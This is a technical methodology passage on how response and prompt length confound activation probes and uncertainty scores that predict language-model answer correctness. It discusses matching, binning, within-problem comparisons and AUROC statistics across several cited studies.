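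Many graders compare the words in a response with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the response is "The capital of France is Paris". One of the response's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, while recall is 1 because the response contains the whole reference. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.29, so a grader with the common threshold of 0.5 marks the response wrong, although "Paris" alone would have scored 1.

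Suppose 70 of 100 short responses and 70 of 100 long responses are right, so length is unrelated to correctness. If the grader marks half of the right long answers wrong, length predicts the grader's labels with an AUROC of 0.68. A probe trained on these labels would also learn to detect length, and testing it on new responses with the same grader would not reveal the problem.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven graders, four models and four question-answering datasets. Length alone did about as well as the other measures when the grader compared words or text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). When language models were the judges, length ranked last. Four people checked each of 450 responses, and the language-model judges' grades matched theirs most closely. This supports the ranking obtained with those judges, although a judge could introduce another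 bias if the same model also produces the confidence score.

Althoubi replies that exact-match grading avoids the problem because the grader compares only the final number or option letter, regardless of how much text comes before it. Althoubi discloses one exception on multiple-choice questions, where Gemma sometimes gives a calculated value instead of an option letter and the grader marks it wrong. These responses tend to be longer. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between response length and having no usable option is 0.475. Althoubi notes that this inflates length's AUROC on multiple choice but says it can't affect the open-ended results.

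The open-ended results have a similar weakness, however. The grader also marks a response wrong if it contains no answer, and most such responses reached the token limit. On AIME, they make up 25% to 35% of the wrong responses from the four reasoning configurations. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the share is about 11%. If those were all longer than every right response, excluding them would lower length's AUROC from 0.868 to about 0.85. The effect on AIME could be much larger. Excluding them would barely change Gemma-3-27B's AUROC of 0.929 on MATH-500, since under 1% of its wrong responses there lacked an answer.

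### Length in disguise or a sign of uncertainty

Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are "length wearing a semantic costume". But an uncertain model might write more because it hedges and rechecks its work. Length would then partly result from uncertainty, so residualising would remove some of the signal along with the confound. The fall to 0.474 is consistent with both explanations, because the calculation above uses only how well hedging and length predict correctness and how closely they correlate.

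Devic and colleagues favour the uncertainty account. They counted forking tokens, which occur where the model's prediction is spread over many possible continuations. Examples include "maybe" and "wait", but also words that express doubt less obviously, such as "Therefore". For OpenThinker2-32B, the count of the 50 strongest forking tokens had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length and 0.739 for the two combined. The count and length are nearly interchangeable as predictors, but this again doesn't show which one explains the other.

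The figures don't quite support Althoubi's claim that the hedging result is the reason these counts work. Putting the averages from Devic and colleagues into the rank formula gives 0.238 − 0.228ρ, which is positive for every possible correlation ρ. With ρ between 0.8 and 0.9, the forking-token count would keep a weak signal after residualising on length, with an AUROC of about 0.57 to 0.59.

Althoubi also fitted a classifier to six measures together and found that it gave the hedge count almost no weight when length was available. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, though, length had even less weight than hedging (−0.015 compared with −0.029). Agreement among the eight answers had a weight of 1.018, so it probably made both length and hedging redundant.

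Experiments that change the text give better evidence about cause and effect. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced only the first token of a partly written reasoning trace. When the new token was one that usually begins longer reasoning, the model went on to write significantly more. Word choice can therefore lengthen a response by itself, although the experiment wasn't about hedges. *U-Space* (2026) tested the effect of length by fixing the question and answer and lengthening the reasoning between them, without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Uncertainty estimates still changed, rising or falling depending on how they combined the tokens.

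Some measures of uncertainty do seem to carry information beyond length. In *Know What You Know* (2026), wrong final answers from distilled DeepSeek-R1 models tended to have more spread-out token predictions than right ones of similar length. That comparison accounts only for the length of the final answer, so the reasoning before it could still differ in length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, across ten models, the fraction of steps in failed lines of reasoning predicted correctness better than length did. Failed attempts make a response longer, which may be part of why length predicts errors.

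For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a hedge count adds almost no information once response length is known. It is still unclear whether the hedges reflect uncertainty. One test would be to replace "Wait" with a neutral word partway through a response, let the model continue, and measure both the remaining length and the accuracy. If the responses got shorter but were no less accurate, hedging would be adding length without helping the model correct its mistakes.

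## Length-matched subsampling and binning in a reasoning-versus-recall study

Regression removes the effect of length by assuming a curve that relates length to the measurement, and the wrong curve can create or hide a gap between groups. Matching avoids this assumption by comparing only texts of similar length, but it discards data.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) asked whether a single direction in a model's activations separates reasoning tasks from factual recall. The reasoning tasks were MATH-500 problems, and the recall tasks were short factual questions from PopQA. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and 1,024-dimensional activation vectors. Nabi used the activations at the prompt's last token, so the relevant length is the prompt's, not the response's.

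PopQA questions are mostly very short, while MATH-500 problems are longer and vary more in length. A classifier given only the prompt's token count identified the task type with about 96.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994. The activations also formed two clear groups when Nabi plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most, but prompt length alone could have produced that separation.

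Nabi then paired maths problems with factual questions of almost the same length. This left only 20 examples, ten of each type, or 2% of the maths problems. The two groups still looked separate in the plot, but Nabi considered the sample too small for a reliable test and gave no probe score. A linear probe with 1,024 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 20 examples, so high accuracy on its training data would not have been evidence of a real difference between the groups.

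For the main analysis, Nabi added maths problems from GSM8K and questions from TriviaQA. Removing duplicates left a pool of 97,477 prompts. Nabi sorted these into bins ten tokens wide and used the bins to select 200 prompts of each type with similar length distributions. All results except those in the first row come from five-fold cross-validation on these 400 prompts.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
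|---|---|---|
| Prompt length, before matching | 96.5% | 0.994 |
| Prompt length, after matching | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Words in the prompt | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| Linear probe trained on shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.48 |

Prompt length alone can't explain the probe's near-perfect score. But the words in the prompt predict the task type almost as well as the activations do, and a single direction reaches an AUROC of about 0.99 even in the first layer. Nabi therefore claims only that the activations separate these particular groups of tasks, not that the direction represents reasoning.

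Response length also remains uncontrolled. Maths problems usually need longer responses than trivia questions, so even if every prompt had the same length, a probe could separate the two groups using the estimate of response length that Merzouk and colleagues found at the end of prompts.

### Pairs and histograms

To match responses in pairs, a researcher first sets the largest allowed length difference, often called a caliper. For each response in the smaller group, the researcher then finds the unused response in the other group with the closest length and keeps the pair if the difference is within the caliper. The researcher discards responses left without a partner.

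The order of pairing matters when partners are scarce. Suppose two right answers have 1,000 and 1,090 tokens, two wrong ones have 1,050 and 1,180, and paired answers can differ by at most 100 tokens. Pairing the 1,050-token answer with its closest match, the 1,090-token one, leaves the 1,180-token answer without a partner in range. Pairing 1,000 with 1,050 and 1,090 with 1,180 keeps all four. Sorting both groups by length and pairing from the shortest up, while skipping any response too short to pair with the next one in the other group, always gives the most pairs possible.

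Equalising histograms is less strict. The researcher divides the range of lengths into bins, counts the right and wrong answers in each bin, and keeps all of the smaller group plus an equal number chosen at random from the larger one. A bin with 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones contributes 6 of each, and a bin that contains only one group contributes nothing.

A researcher can also match one group to the other's full length distribution. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and, for each bin, drew as many user requests as there were questions in that bin. This keeps the benchmark's mix of lengths, but it requires enough user requests in every bin.

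When the larger group has more cases than the match needs, the result depends partly on which ones are randomly selected. Esmeyer, Schmidt and Blankenburg (2025) dealt with this in a brain-decoding study, *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*. They ran the decoding on 100 random subsets of trials, each balanced across decisions for button-press direction and task rule, and averaged the accuracy maps. The results closely resembled those from all the trials.

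Repeated draws make the result depend less on which cases are chosen from the larger group, but they add no cases to the smaller one. If only ten short maths problems exist, all 100 subsets contain the same ten. The spread of results across subsets is therefore not a confidence interval, and it would be zero if matching allowed only one subset. The researcher can get a better interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the original cases with replacement and repeats the matching on each new sample.

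### Length differences inside a bin

Two groups with equal counts in every bin can still differ in length. In a bin for prompts of 30 to 39 tokens, the factual questions may cluster near 30 and the maths problems near 39.

If each group has a share pₖ of its cases in bin k, and length has an AUROC of Aₖ within that bin, then length's AUROC across the whole matched set is

0.5 + Σ pₖ²(Aₖ − 0.5).

Only pairs from the same bin can move length's AUROC away from 0.5, because in pairs from different bins each group is equally likely to have the longer text. With ten equally full bins, length's AUROC can't exceed 0.55.

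The value of 0.66 in Nabi's matched set is therefore surprisingly high. Even if every maths problem were longer than every factual question in its bin, about a third of all maths-recall pairs would have to share a bin to reach 0.66. Either most of the 400 prompts fall into about three bins, or the bins do not contain quite equal numbers of maths and recall prompts. With 97,477 prompts to choose from, Nabi could probably have matched many of them on exact token count.

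The statistician William Cochran calculated in 1968 that dividing data into five equal-sized bins by a confound typically removes about 90% of the bias the confound causes, as long as the outcome rises or falls steadily with it. For a bell-shaped confound and a small difference between the groups being compared, two bins remove 64%, five remove 90% and ten remove 96%. The remaining bias can still be large in absolute terms, since right and wrong answers in Su and colleagues' MATH experiment differed by 3,646 tokens on average, and a tenth of that is 365 tokens.

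Most of the remaining difference is probably in the bin with the longest responses. Reasoning traces have a long tail, so the top fifth might run from 8,000 to 30,000 tokens, with right answers mostly near the bottom of that range. Using bins with a fixed ratio between their upper and lower limits, such as 8,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 12,500, reduces this problem, but the bins in the tail may contain few responses.

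Narrower bins leave smaller length differences within each bin, but more of them contain only one group. A reasonable compromise is to use the widest bins in which length alone predicts the group with an AUROC close to 0.5, and to choose them before looking at the probe's results. Repeating the analysis with a few other widths shows whether the result depends on the bin width.

### Comparing uncertainty scores within length bins

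Stratified binning avoids the need for equal counts. The researcher calculates an AUROC separately in each bin from all its right and wrong answers, then takes a weighted average:

binned AUROC = Σ wₖAₖ / Σ wₖ.

*U-Space* applied this method to response length. It tested three reasoning models with tens of billions of parameters (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. The study repeated this three times with one response per question, and excluded responses that were cut off or had no readable answer. For each model, benchmark and repetition, it divided the responses into ten equal-sized bins by token count and weighted each bin's AUROC by its number of responses.

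They tested a new score called U-Lens, which uses activations but no correctness labels. They collected words that express doubt or certainty, found the directions in the activations that promote those words, and subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt ones. This produced four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. U-Lens measures how strongly the activations at the end of the reasoning point in these directions, and multiplies the result by the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the predictions spread over possible next tokens.

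The table compares U-Lens with four of the other scores. Feature-Gaps is the closest to an ordinary probe because it fits a direction to labelled examples. TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much its predictions change.

| Score | AUROC, all responses | AUROC within length bins |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 |
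| Average entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

Length's score falls almost to chance within the ten bins, so binning removed most of its influence. TokUR beats average entropy across all responses but scores lower than it within the bins. Binning reduces Feature-Gaps' margin over chance by 29% and U-Lens's by 9%.

U-Lens combines activations with entropy, and the entropy score alone also performs well after controlling for length. The activation part alone averages 0.669 within the bins, which is good evidence that activations contain information about correctness beyond response length. But each bin compares answers to different questions, so the wrong answers may come from harder questions. Ruling this out would require comparing answers to the same question.

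*U-Space* weighted each bin's AUROC by its number of responses, which can give too much influence to bins with very few errors. Suppose one bin has 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.90, while another has 50 of each and an AUROC of 0.70. Weighting by responses gives an average of 0.80. The first bin contains only 475 right-wrong pairs and the second has 2,500, so weighting by pairs gives 0.73. The pair-weighted average is more precise because the standard error is about 0.09 in the first bin and 0.05 in the second. Weighting by responses better represents the ordinary mix of lengths, though.

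Averaging across bins can also hide differences between them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared behaviours in reasoning models and comparison models within the same five word-count ranges. Among models that accept images, the reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty more often in all five ranges, corrected themselves more often in four, and tested hypotheses more often in three.

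### How imprecise a small matched sample is

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. With n₁ positive cases, n₀ negative ones and a true AUROC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.70 and ten cases on each side, the top of the fraction is 0.21 + 9 × 0.048 + 9 × 0.086, or about 1.42. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 0.12.

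| Cases on each side | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.47 to 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

With ten cases on each side, a result of 0.70 could come from either a useless probe or an excellent one. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 after matching could also be due to chance. Drawing many random subsets from a very large second group would lower the standard error only to between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on which group is scarce.

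Saghir (2026) encountered this problem in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* when matching harmful and ordinary prompts by length. On one dataset, matching reduced 200 prompts on each side to 14. The AUROC was 0.556, with a 95% interval from 0.376 to 0.801.

A very small sample can still be informative if the separation is perfect. If a probe's scores were unrelated to the type of task, it would have a one in 184,756 chance of ranking all ten maths problems above all ten factual questions. Nabi could therefore have trained a probe on the unmatched prompts and tested it on the 20 matched ones. A perfect ranking would have been strong evidence that the probe did not depend only on prompt length, though a middling score would have been largely inconclusive.

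### Matching changes which responses are compared

A length-matched sample covers only the lengths found in both groups, and it changes how common each length is. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided responses to MATH-500 into tenths by length. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 91.1% in the third tenth, 51.1% in the ninth and 24.4% in the last.

These percentages are consistent with 45 responses in each tenth. If so, equalising the histograms would keep 8 responses from the third tenth (4 right and 4 wrong), 44 from the ninth and 22 from the last. Long responses would dominate the matched sample, although most of the model's right answers are shorter.

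The short wrong answers and long right ones that remain after matching may also be unusual. A short wrong answer may come from misreading the question, while a long right one may come from finding and correcting a mistake. A probe that detects when a model is struggling could work well on ordinary errors but miss the misreadings. Its AUROC would then fall even if it did not use length.

The overlap differs between models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still 84.4% accurate on the longest tenth of its responses, only a few points below its peak, so wrong answers are the scarcer group even among long responses.

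Matching reversed the ranking of two scores in Saghir's study, which measured how unusual a prompt's activations looked compared with those of ordinary prompts. On a set of spam messages, one score's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after matching, while the other's rose from 0.528 to 0.805. For Saghir's main score, matching kept only 30% of the messages. The changes could come from removing length differences, changing the mix of messages, or both. Discarding cases can raise a score, as it did when Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from brain scans.

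A token limit can make response lengths too similar to match or bin. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared uncertainty scores within five ranges of response length on one dataset, but could not do so on another, where 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's valid responses reached the 256-token limit. The number of tokens generated barely varies among those responses, so it can hardly explain a gap between them. But the limit hides how much longer each response would have been, and the activations may still contain an estimate of that.

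### When to retrain the probe

As with residualised activations, a researcher can keep the original probe after matching or train a new one. Testing the original probe on the matched responses makes sense when the probe is already in use, or when the researcher wants to know how much a published result depended on length. Only the test responses then need matching, so the training set can stay large.

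Activations can contain information about correctness even when a probe scores low in that test. Suppose one activation tracks length and another contains a weaker sign of correctness. Right and wrong answers differ by two standard deviations on the first and by one on the second, and the two activations vary independently within each group. The best linear probe gives the first activation twice the weight of the second and reaches an AUROC of 0.94. If matching removes the difference in length between the groups but leaves the variation within each group unchanged, the original probe's AUROC falls to 0.62. A new probe trained on matched responses can give length no weight and reach 0.76.

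Retraining is therefore better when the claim is about what the activations contain. But a new probe may do worse simply because it has fewer training examples. To check this, the researcher can train another probe on an unmatched random sample of the same size and see how much of the drop in performance still occurs. The researcher should also match lengths separately within the training and test sets, so that no response appears in both.

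Nabi trained new probes on the 400 matched prompts. The probes' near-perfect scores show that the activations still separated the two types of task, but not whether a probe trained on the original MATH-500 and PopQA prompts had relied on length. *U-Space* compared existing scores within length bins, so the fall in Feature-Gaps does not show how well a direction trained on length-matched responses would have performed.

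Retraining a probe can also hide changes in the direction it uses. Nabi repeated the analysis on a version of the model that had received further reinforcement learning. New probes again reached an AUROC of 1.00, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new probe directions was only 0.44, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The old direction might still have separated the tasks in the new model, since several directions can do so almost perfectly, but finding out would have required testing the old probe on the new activations.

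## Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same problem

Responses of the same length can come from problems of very different difficulty, so a probe can do well after length matching just by telling easy problems from hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model answers an easy problem and a hard problem ten times each, and gets nine answers right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A score assigns 1 to every answer to the easy problem and 0 to every answer to the hard one.

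The 20 answers form 100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 81 of them, the two tie in 18, and the wrong answer has the higher score in one. Counting ties as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. But all ten answers to a given problem have the same score, so the AUROC within each problem is 0.50. The score shows which problem the model usually solves, but not which answers to a given problem are right.

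If λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC in same-problem pairs) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC in different-problem pairs).

In the example, λ is 0.18, and the sum is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. λ shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. Zhou and colleagues tested measures of a model's certainty on 15 combinations of model and benchmark, where same-problem pairs made up less than 1% of the total on average. Their best-performing measure had an AUROC of 0.801 in different-problem pairs and 0.583 in same-problem pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, so the weaker same-problem result barely affected it. If a study samples only one answer per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC includes no same-problem comparisons.

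### A probe that reads only difficulty

A real probe can behave much like the score in the example. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used a public dataset in which a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. Bulut ran the responses back through the model and trained a probe on the activations of the first four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong responses to compare, its average within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). Probes at nine later points, up to token 512, were also indistinguishable from chance within problems.

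Difficulty alone gives a higher pooled AUROC than the probe. Bulut scored each response by the share of the other 255 responses to the same problem that were right, which gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981. The within-problem AUROC of this score is 0, an artefact of leaving out the response being scored. If 100 of the 256 responses are right, each right response has 99 right ones among the others and each wrong response has 100, so every wrong response scores higher. A score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.50.

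The same applies to any probe that reads the end of the prompt, because the activations there are identical for every response to a problem. The estimate of response length that Merzouk and colleagues found there therefore can't distinguish between two responses to the same problem. The activations can differ only after the model has sampled different tokens. Many reasoning responses open with the same few words, which may help explain the chance-level result at token 4 but can't explain the one at token 512.

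Bulut also trained a probe for within-problem comparisons, after subtracting each problem's average activations. It scored 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem found a clear early signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, wrong responses were far shorter than right ones, with a median of 2,364 characters versus 15,321 in one and 1,299 versus 5,168 in the other. Bulut attributes this to the model sometimes answering without reasoning. A probe could do well on these two problems by detecting only that a response will be short. In the third problem, right and wrong responses had similar lengths, so length can't explain the signal, but only 17 of the 256 responses were wrong.

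Other probes retain some of their accuracy among answers to the same problem. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a probe on ten answers per question. Its AUROC within questions was well above chance on every dataset, but always below its overall AUROC. Counting how many of the ten answers agreed worked about as well.

### Reading the first 48 tokens

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, also looked for an early sign of correctness and found one that partly held up in the within-problem comparison. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs each token through the same 48 layers repeatedly, here four times. It read a few generated facts and rules and decided whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question, each up to 448 tokens long.

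In Kirin's earlier test, the probe read everything before the final-answer line. An audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. In the new test, Kirin cut every answer after 48 tokens and excluded those that had already stated an answer. It then applied a linear probe to the activations averaged over the prompt and those 48 tokens.

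On 599 new questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. However, the lengths of a question's prompt and required proof predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore specified a new analysis in advance and ran it on 1,164 harder questions. The new baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about the question, including proof length, prompt length and which option was correct.

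| Predictor | AUROC across questions | Same-question pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Activations | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the baseline nearly matches the activations. Adding the activations to the baseline raises the AUROC by 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on how the software divides the questions for cross-validation. It did so in 16 of 31 random divisions.

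The last column compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, using 73 pairs from 43 held-out questions. The question facts are identical for both answers, so they can't distinguish the two, and the baseline falls almost to chance. Difficulty is also identical, so it can't explain why the activations rank the right answer higher in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%). When Kirin scored every question with a probe trained on other questions, the share was 71% of 237 pairs. In the first set of questions, it was 68% of 209 pairs.

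### When the answer appears

Length might explain these results, though. Kirin recorded where the conclusion first appeared in each answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs, it appeared earlier in the wrong answer, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics, where wrong answers run longer. Always choosing the answer that reached its conclusion later would be correct in 78% of pairs, more often than the probe. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of the 185 pairs where the wrong answer concluded first, but in only 52% of the other 52 pairs. Kirin concludes that the probe mostly detects wrong answers that will reach their conclusion early.

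A probe that read only timing should do worse than chance on the pairs where the observed accuracy was 52%, because it would favour the later answer whether or not it was right. If it identified the later answer 76% of the time, it would be correct in 76% of the 185 pairs where the right answer came later and only 24% of the 52 pairs where it came earlier. The observed 52% is well above 24%, by more than sampling error would explain if the pairs were independent. Weighting the two groups equally, so that being later helps the right answer as often as it hurts, gives an average of 64%. This suggests that the probe reads something besides timing. But the two answers may have been closer together in time in the smaller group, which would make timing harder to read and bring a timing-only probe nearer to 50%. Kirin ran the timing checks after seeing the main result, so they also need repeating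 on new questions.

The early wrong answers may partly reflect Kirin's decision to leave out responses that never gave a conclusion. In the second set, about 30% of responses had no usable final answer, and 36% reached the 448-token limit. Counting responses without a conclusion as wrong, as many mathematics studies do, would have added many long wrong answers.

The probe also did no better than a simple classifier given only the words and characters in the prompt and the same 48 tokens, which correctly ranked 75% of the 73 pairs and 76% of all 237. A model computes its activations from the text so far, so two answers to the same question can have different activations only if their texts differ. A good enough text classifier could therefore match any probe. Here a simple one was enough, so the result is not evidence that the activations encode more about the model's errors than is apparent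 from the text.

Kirin tried to repeat the within-question result elsewhere, but the results were inconclusive. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. On another version of the model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%. Timing barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on GSM8K (AUROC 0.53), so a probe that relied on timing would have had little signal to use there.

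Kirin's result and Bulut's are compatible. The first 48 tokens make up more than a tenth of an answer limited to 448 tokens but less than 1% of a 5,000-token reasoning response, so much more of the outcome may be settled by that point in the shorter answers.

### Programs that differ by a small edit

Researchers can also write the pairs themselves and keep the lengths almost the same. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this with diffusion models that write computer programs. These models start from a partly masked sequence and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. A program counted as correct if it passed its tests.

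For ordinary attempts, Miglani and colleagues averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the average for the problem. On 95 attempts at 19 problems by one model, DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a measure of how concentrated the model's own predictions were. The probe's figure is probably too high because the researchers used the same scores to choose the best layer. The attempts could also differ in length, style and other ways.

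The second test used programs with small edits, such as changing "<" to "<=". It compared programs that failed their tests after an edit with programs that still passed after the same kind of edit. The AUROC was 0.670 on 392 edited programs from the MBPP+ benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from HumanEval+. An earlier test with edits to the model's own code gave 0.774.

Miglani and colleagues meant this as a control for style, but it is also a strong control for length. Changing "<" to "<=" adds one character, so token position, pooling and accumulated content are nearly the same in the programs being compared. The programs are also finished, so there is no remaining length to predict. Breaking a program may still make its text less predictable to the model, and a probe could detect that instead of correctness.

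The control also changes the task. A probe that detects a bug in a finished program may not be able to tell that an attempt in progress will fail. The results on edited programs therefore show that activations can carry information about correctness when length hardly varies, but they don't show how much of the 0.842 score on ordinary attempts came from that information.

### Training and testing within problems

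The within-problem AUROC uses only mixed problems, which have at least one right and one wrong answer. As with length bins, the average depends on the weights. Zhou and colleagues weight each problem equally. Their average describes a typical mixed problem, but a single unusual wrong answer can affect it a lot. In Kirin's percentages, each pair counts equally.

Subtracting each problem's average activations, or centring, matters for training but not for testing. It shifts a linear probe's scores by the same amount for every answer to a problem, so their order within the problem stays the same. During training, it stops the probe from using average differences between problems. For a probe like the one used by Miglani and colleagues, whose direction runs from the average failing attempt to the average passing one, centring makes that direction proportional to

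Σ nᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the difference between the average activations of right and wrong answers to problem i, nᵢ is the number of answers to that problem, and pᵢ is the share that are right. A problem with eight answers has a weight of 2 if four are right and 0.875 if only one is. Problems whose answers are all right or all wrong have a weight of zero.

Even after centring, scores should be compared within each problem, not pooled across problems. Pooling shrinks the measured gap between correct and incorrect answers, as one-sided residualising does, because centring removes differences between problems from the scores but not from the correctness labels. In the example with nine right answers on one problem and one on the other, only 36% of the true gap would remain.

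Conditional logistic regression trains on the comparison directly. Ordinary logistic regression could give each problem its own intercept αᵢ to represent how easy it is:

P(right) = σ(αᵢ + w·h),

where h is the activation vector and w contains the probe's weights. But each intercept has only a few answers to estimate it from, and the errors carry over into w. With two answers per problem, the estimated weights come out twice as large as they should, however many problems there are. The conditional version avoids estimating the intercepts. Given that exactly one of two answers is right, the probability that it is the one with activations a, and not the one with activations b, is

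e^(αᵢ + w·a) / (e^(αᵢ + w·a) + e^(αᵢ + w·b)) = σ(w·(a − b)).

The intercept cancels out, so for pairs the method is logistic regression on the difference in activations, with no intercept. Kirin used a probe of this form in a separate experiment on ranking finished answers. With more than two answers, the method compares the actual set of right answers with every other set of the same size. When the activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, the method still needs a penalty on the weights or a reduction in dimensions, because there are usually far fewer pairs than dimensions.

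All answers to the same problem should be kept together, in either the training data or the test data. If most of the wrong answers to one problem give 17, a probe trained on some of them could identify the others by that number. Its within-problem AUROC would then be high even though it had learned nothing that applies to other problems. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because related rows were on both sides of the split.

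Confidence intervals should also group answers by problem. One right answer and three wrong ones make three pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because an unusually low score for the right answer can reverse all three. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole problems with replacement and keep all their answers, and a problem drawn twice has to count twice. Miglani and colleagues' code counted repeated problems only once, so they report no valid intervals for the comparison between the probe and the model's confidence.

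Restricting the analysis to mixed problems also leaves out the easiest and hardest ones, which can account for part of the drop from a pooled AUROC on all problems to a within-problem AUROC on mixed ones. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question were mixed. Certainty was better at ranking questions by how often the model answered them correctly (0.740) than at ranking answers to the same question (0.615). When the researchers used only mixed questions for both, the first figure fell to 0.666, and the remaining difference was no longer clear.

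### Controlling for length within a problem

Responses to the same problem can still differ in length depending on whether they are correct, as the *ShorterBetter* experiment showed. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found the same pattern with 16 responses per question from each of ten reasoning models. It subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness, and found that shorter responses were more likely to be correct for most of the models.

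Reading only a fixed number of tokens from the start of each response removes the effects of position and pooling and limits accumulated content, but the activations may still contain an estimate of the remaining length. An early choice of approach can also affect both the eventual length and the chance of an error. A fixed prefix creates a selection problem when some responses are shorter than the prefix or when, as in Kirin's test, the researcher excludes responses that have already stated an answer.

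The first check is to compare the probe's within-problem AUROC with that of length alone. In Kirin's data, timing ranked more pairs correctly than the probe did, even though the probe read the same number of tokens from every answer. A length baseline calculated across problems could miss this, because length may predict correctness in opposite directions across and within problems.

Conditional logistic regression can include length as an extra predictor. For a pair with probe scores s₁ and s₂ and lengths L₁ and L₂, the probability that the first answer is the right one becomes

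σ(γ(s₁ − s₂) + β(log L₁ − log L₂)).

If γ is clearly above zero on new problems, the probe's score helps predict correctness even when length is available. A logarithmic length term can only fit correctness that always rises or always falls with length, and often it does neither. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three Qwen3 models and looked at problems that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers to the same problem, and fell on both sides. A squared term or a set of length ranges would allow for that shape.

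*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies a similar regression to text, predicting the density of hedging words from correctness, log length, the model and the puzzle. On one set of puzzles, right answers had about 0.4 fewer hedges per 1,000 characters than wrong ones after adjusting for the other variables, with a standard error of 0.13. On a second set, the estimate was too imprecise to be informative. Hedging can therefore carry some information about correctness beyond length and difficulty, but this is not direct evidence about activations.

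Matching lengths within a problem requires many answers to that problem. Suppose three right answers have 2,000, 2,600 and 4,100 tokens, and five wrong ones have 2,500, 4,000, 6,000, 7,500 and 9,000. Of the 15 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, only two have lengths within 10% of each other: 2,600 with 2,500, and 4,100 with 4,000. Many problems with both right and wrong answers would have no such pair if there were only four answers per problem, as in Kirin's study. The collection Bulut used has 256 per problem, which should usually provide enough pairs, except on problems where right and wrong answers hardly overlap in length.

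## Probes against a length-only rule for finding the failing step

A probe that identifies wrong answers doesn't necessarily show at which step the reasoning failed. These fatal steps tend to come late in a reasoning trace, so a method can find many of them without reading the trace. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared several probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps.

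They tested the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in reasoning mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually with four attempts per problem. Each model produced 144,000 traces. The smaller model got 28,699 of its traces wrong and the larger one 24,871.

### How continuations define the failing step

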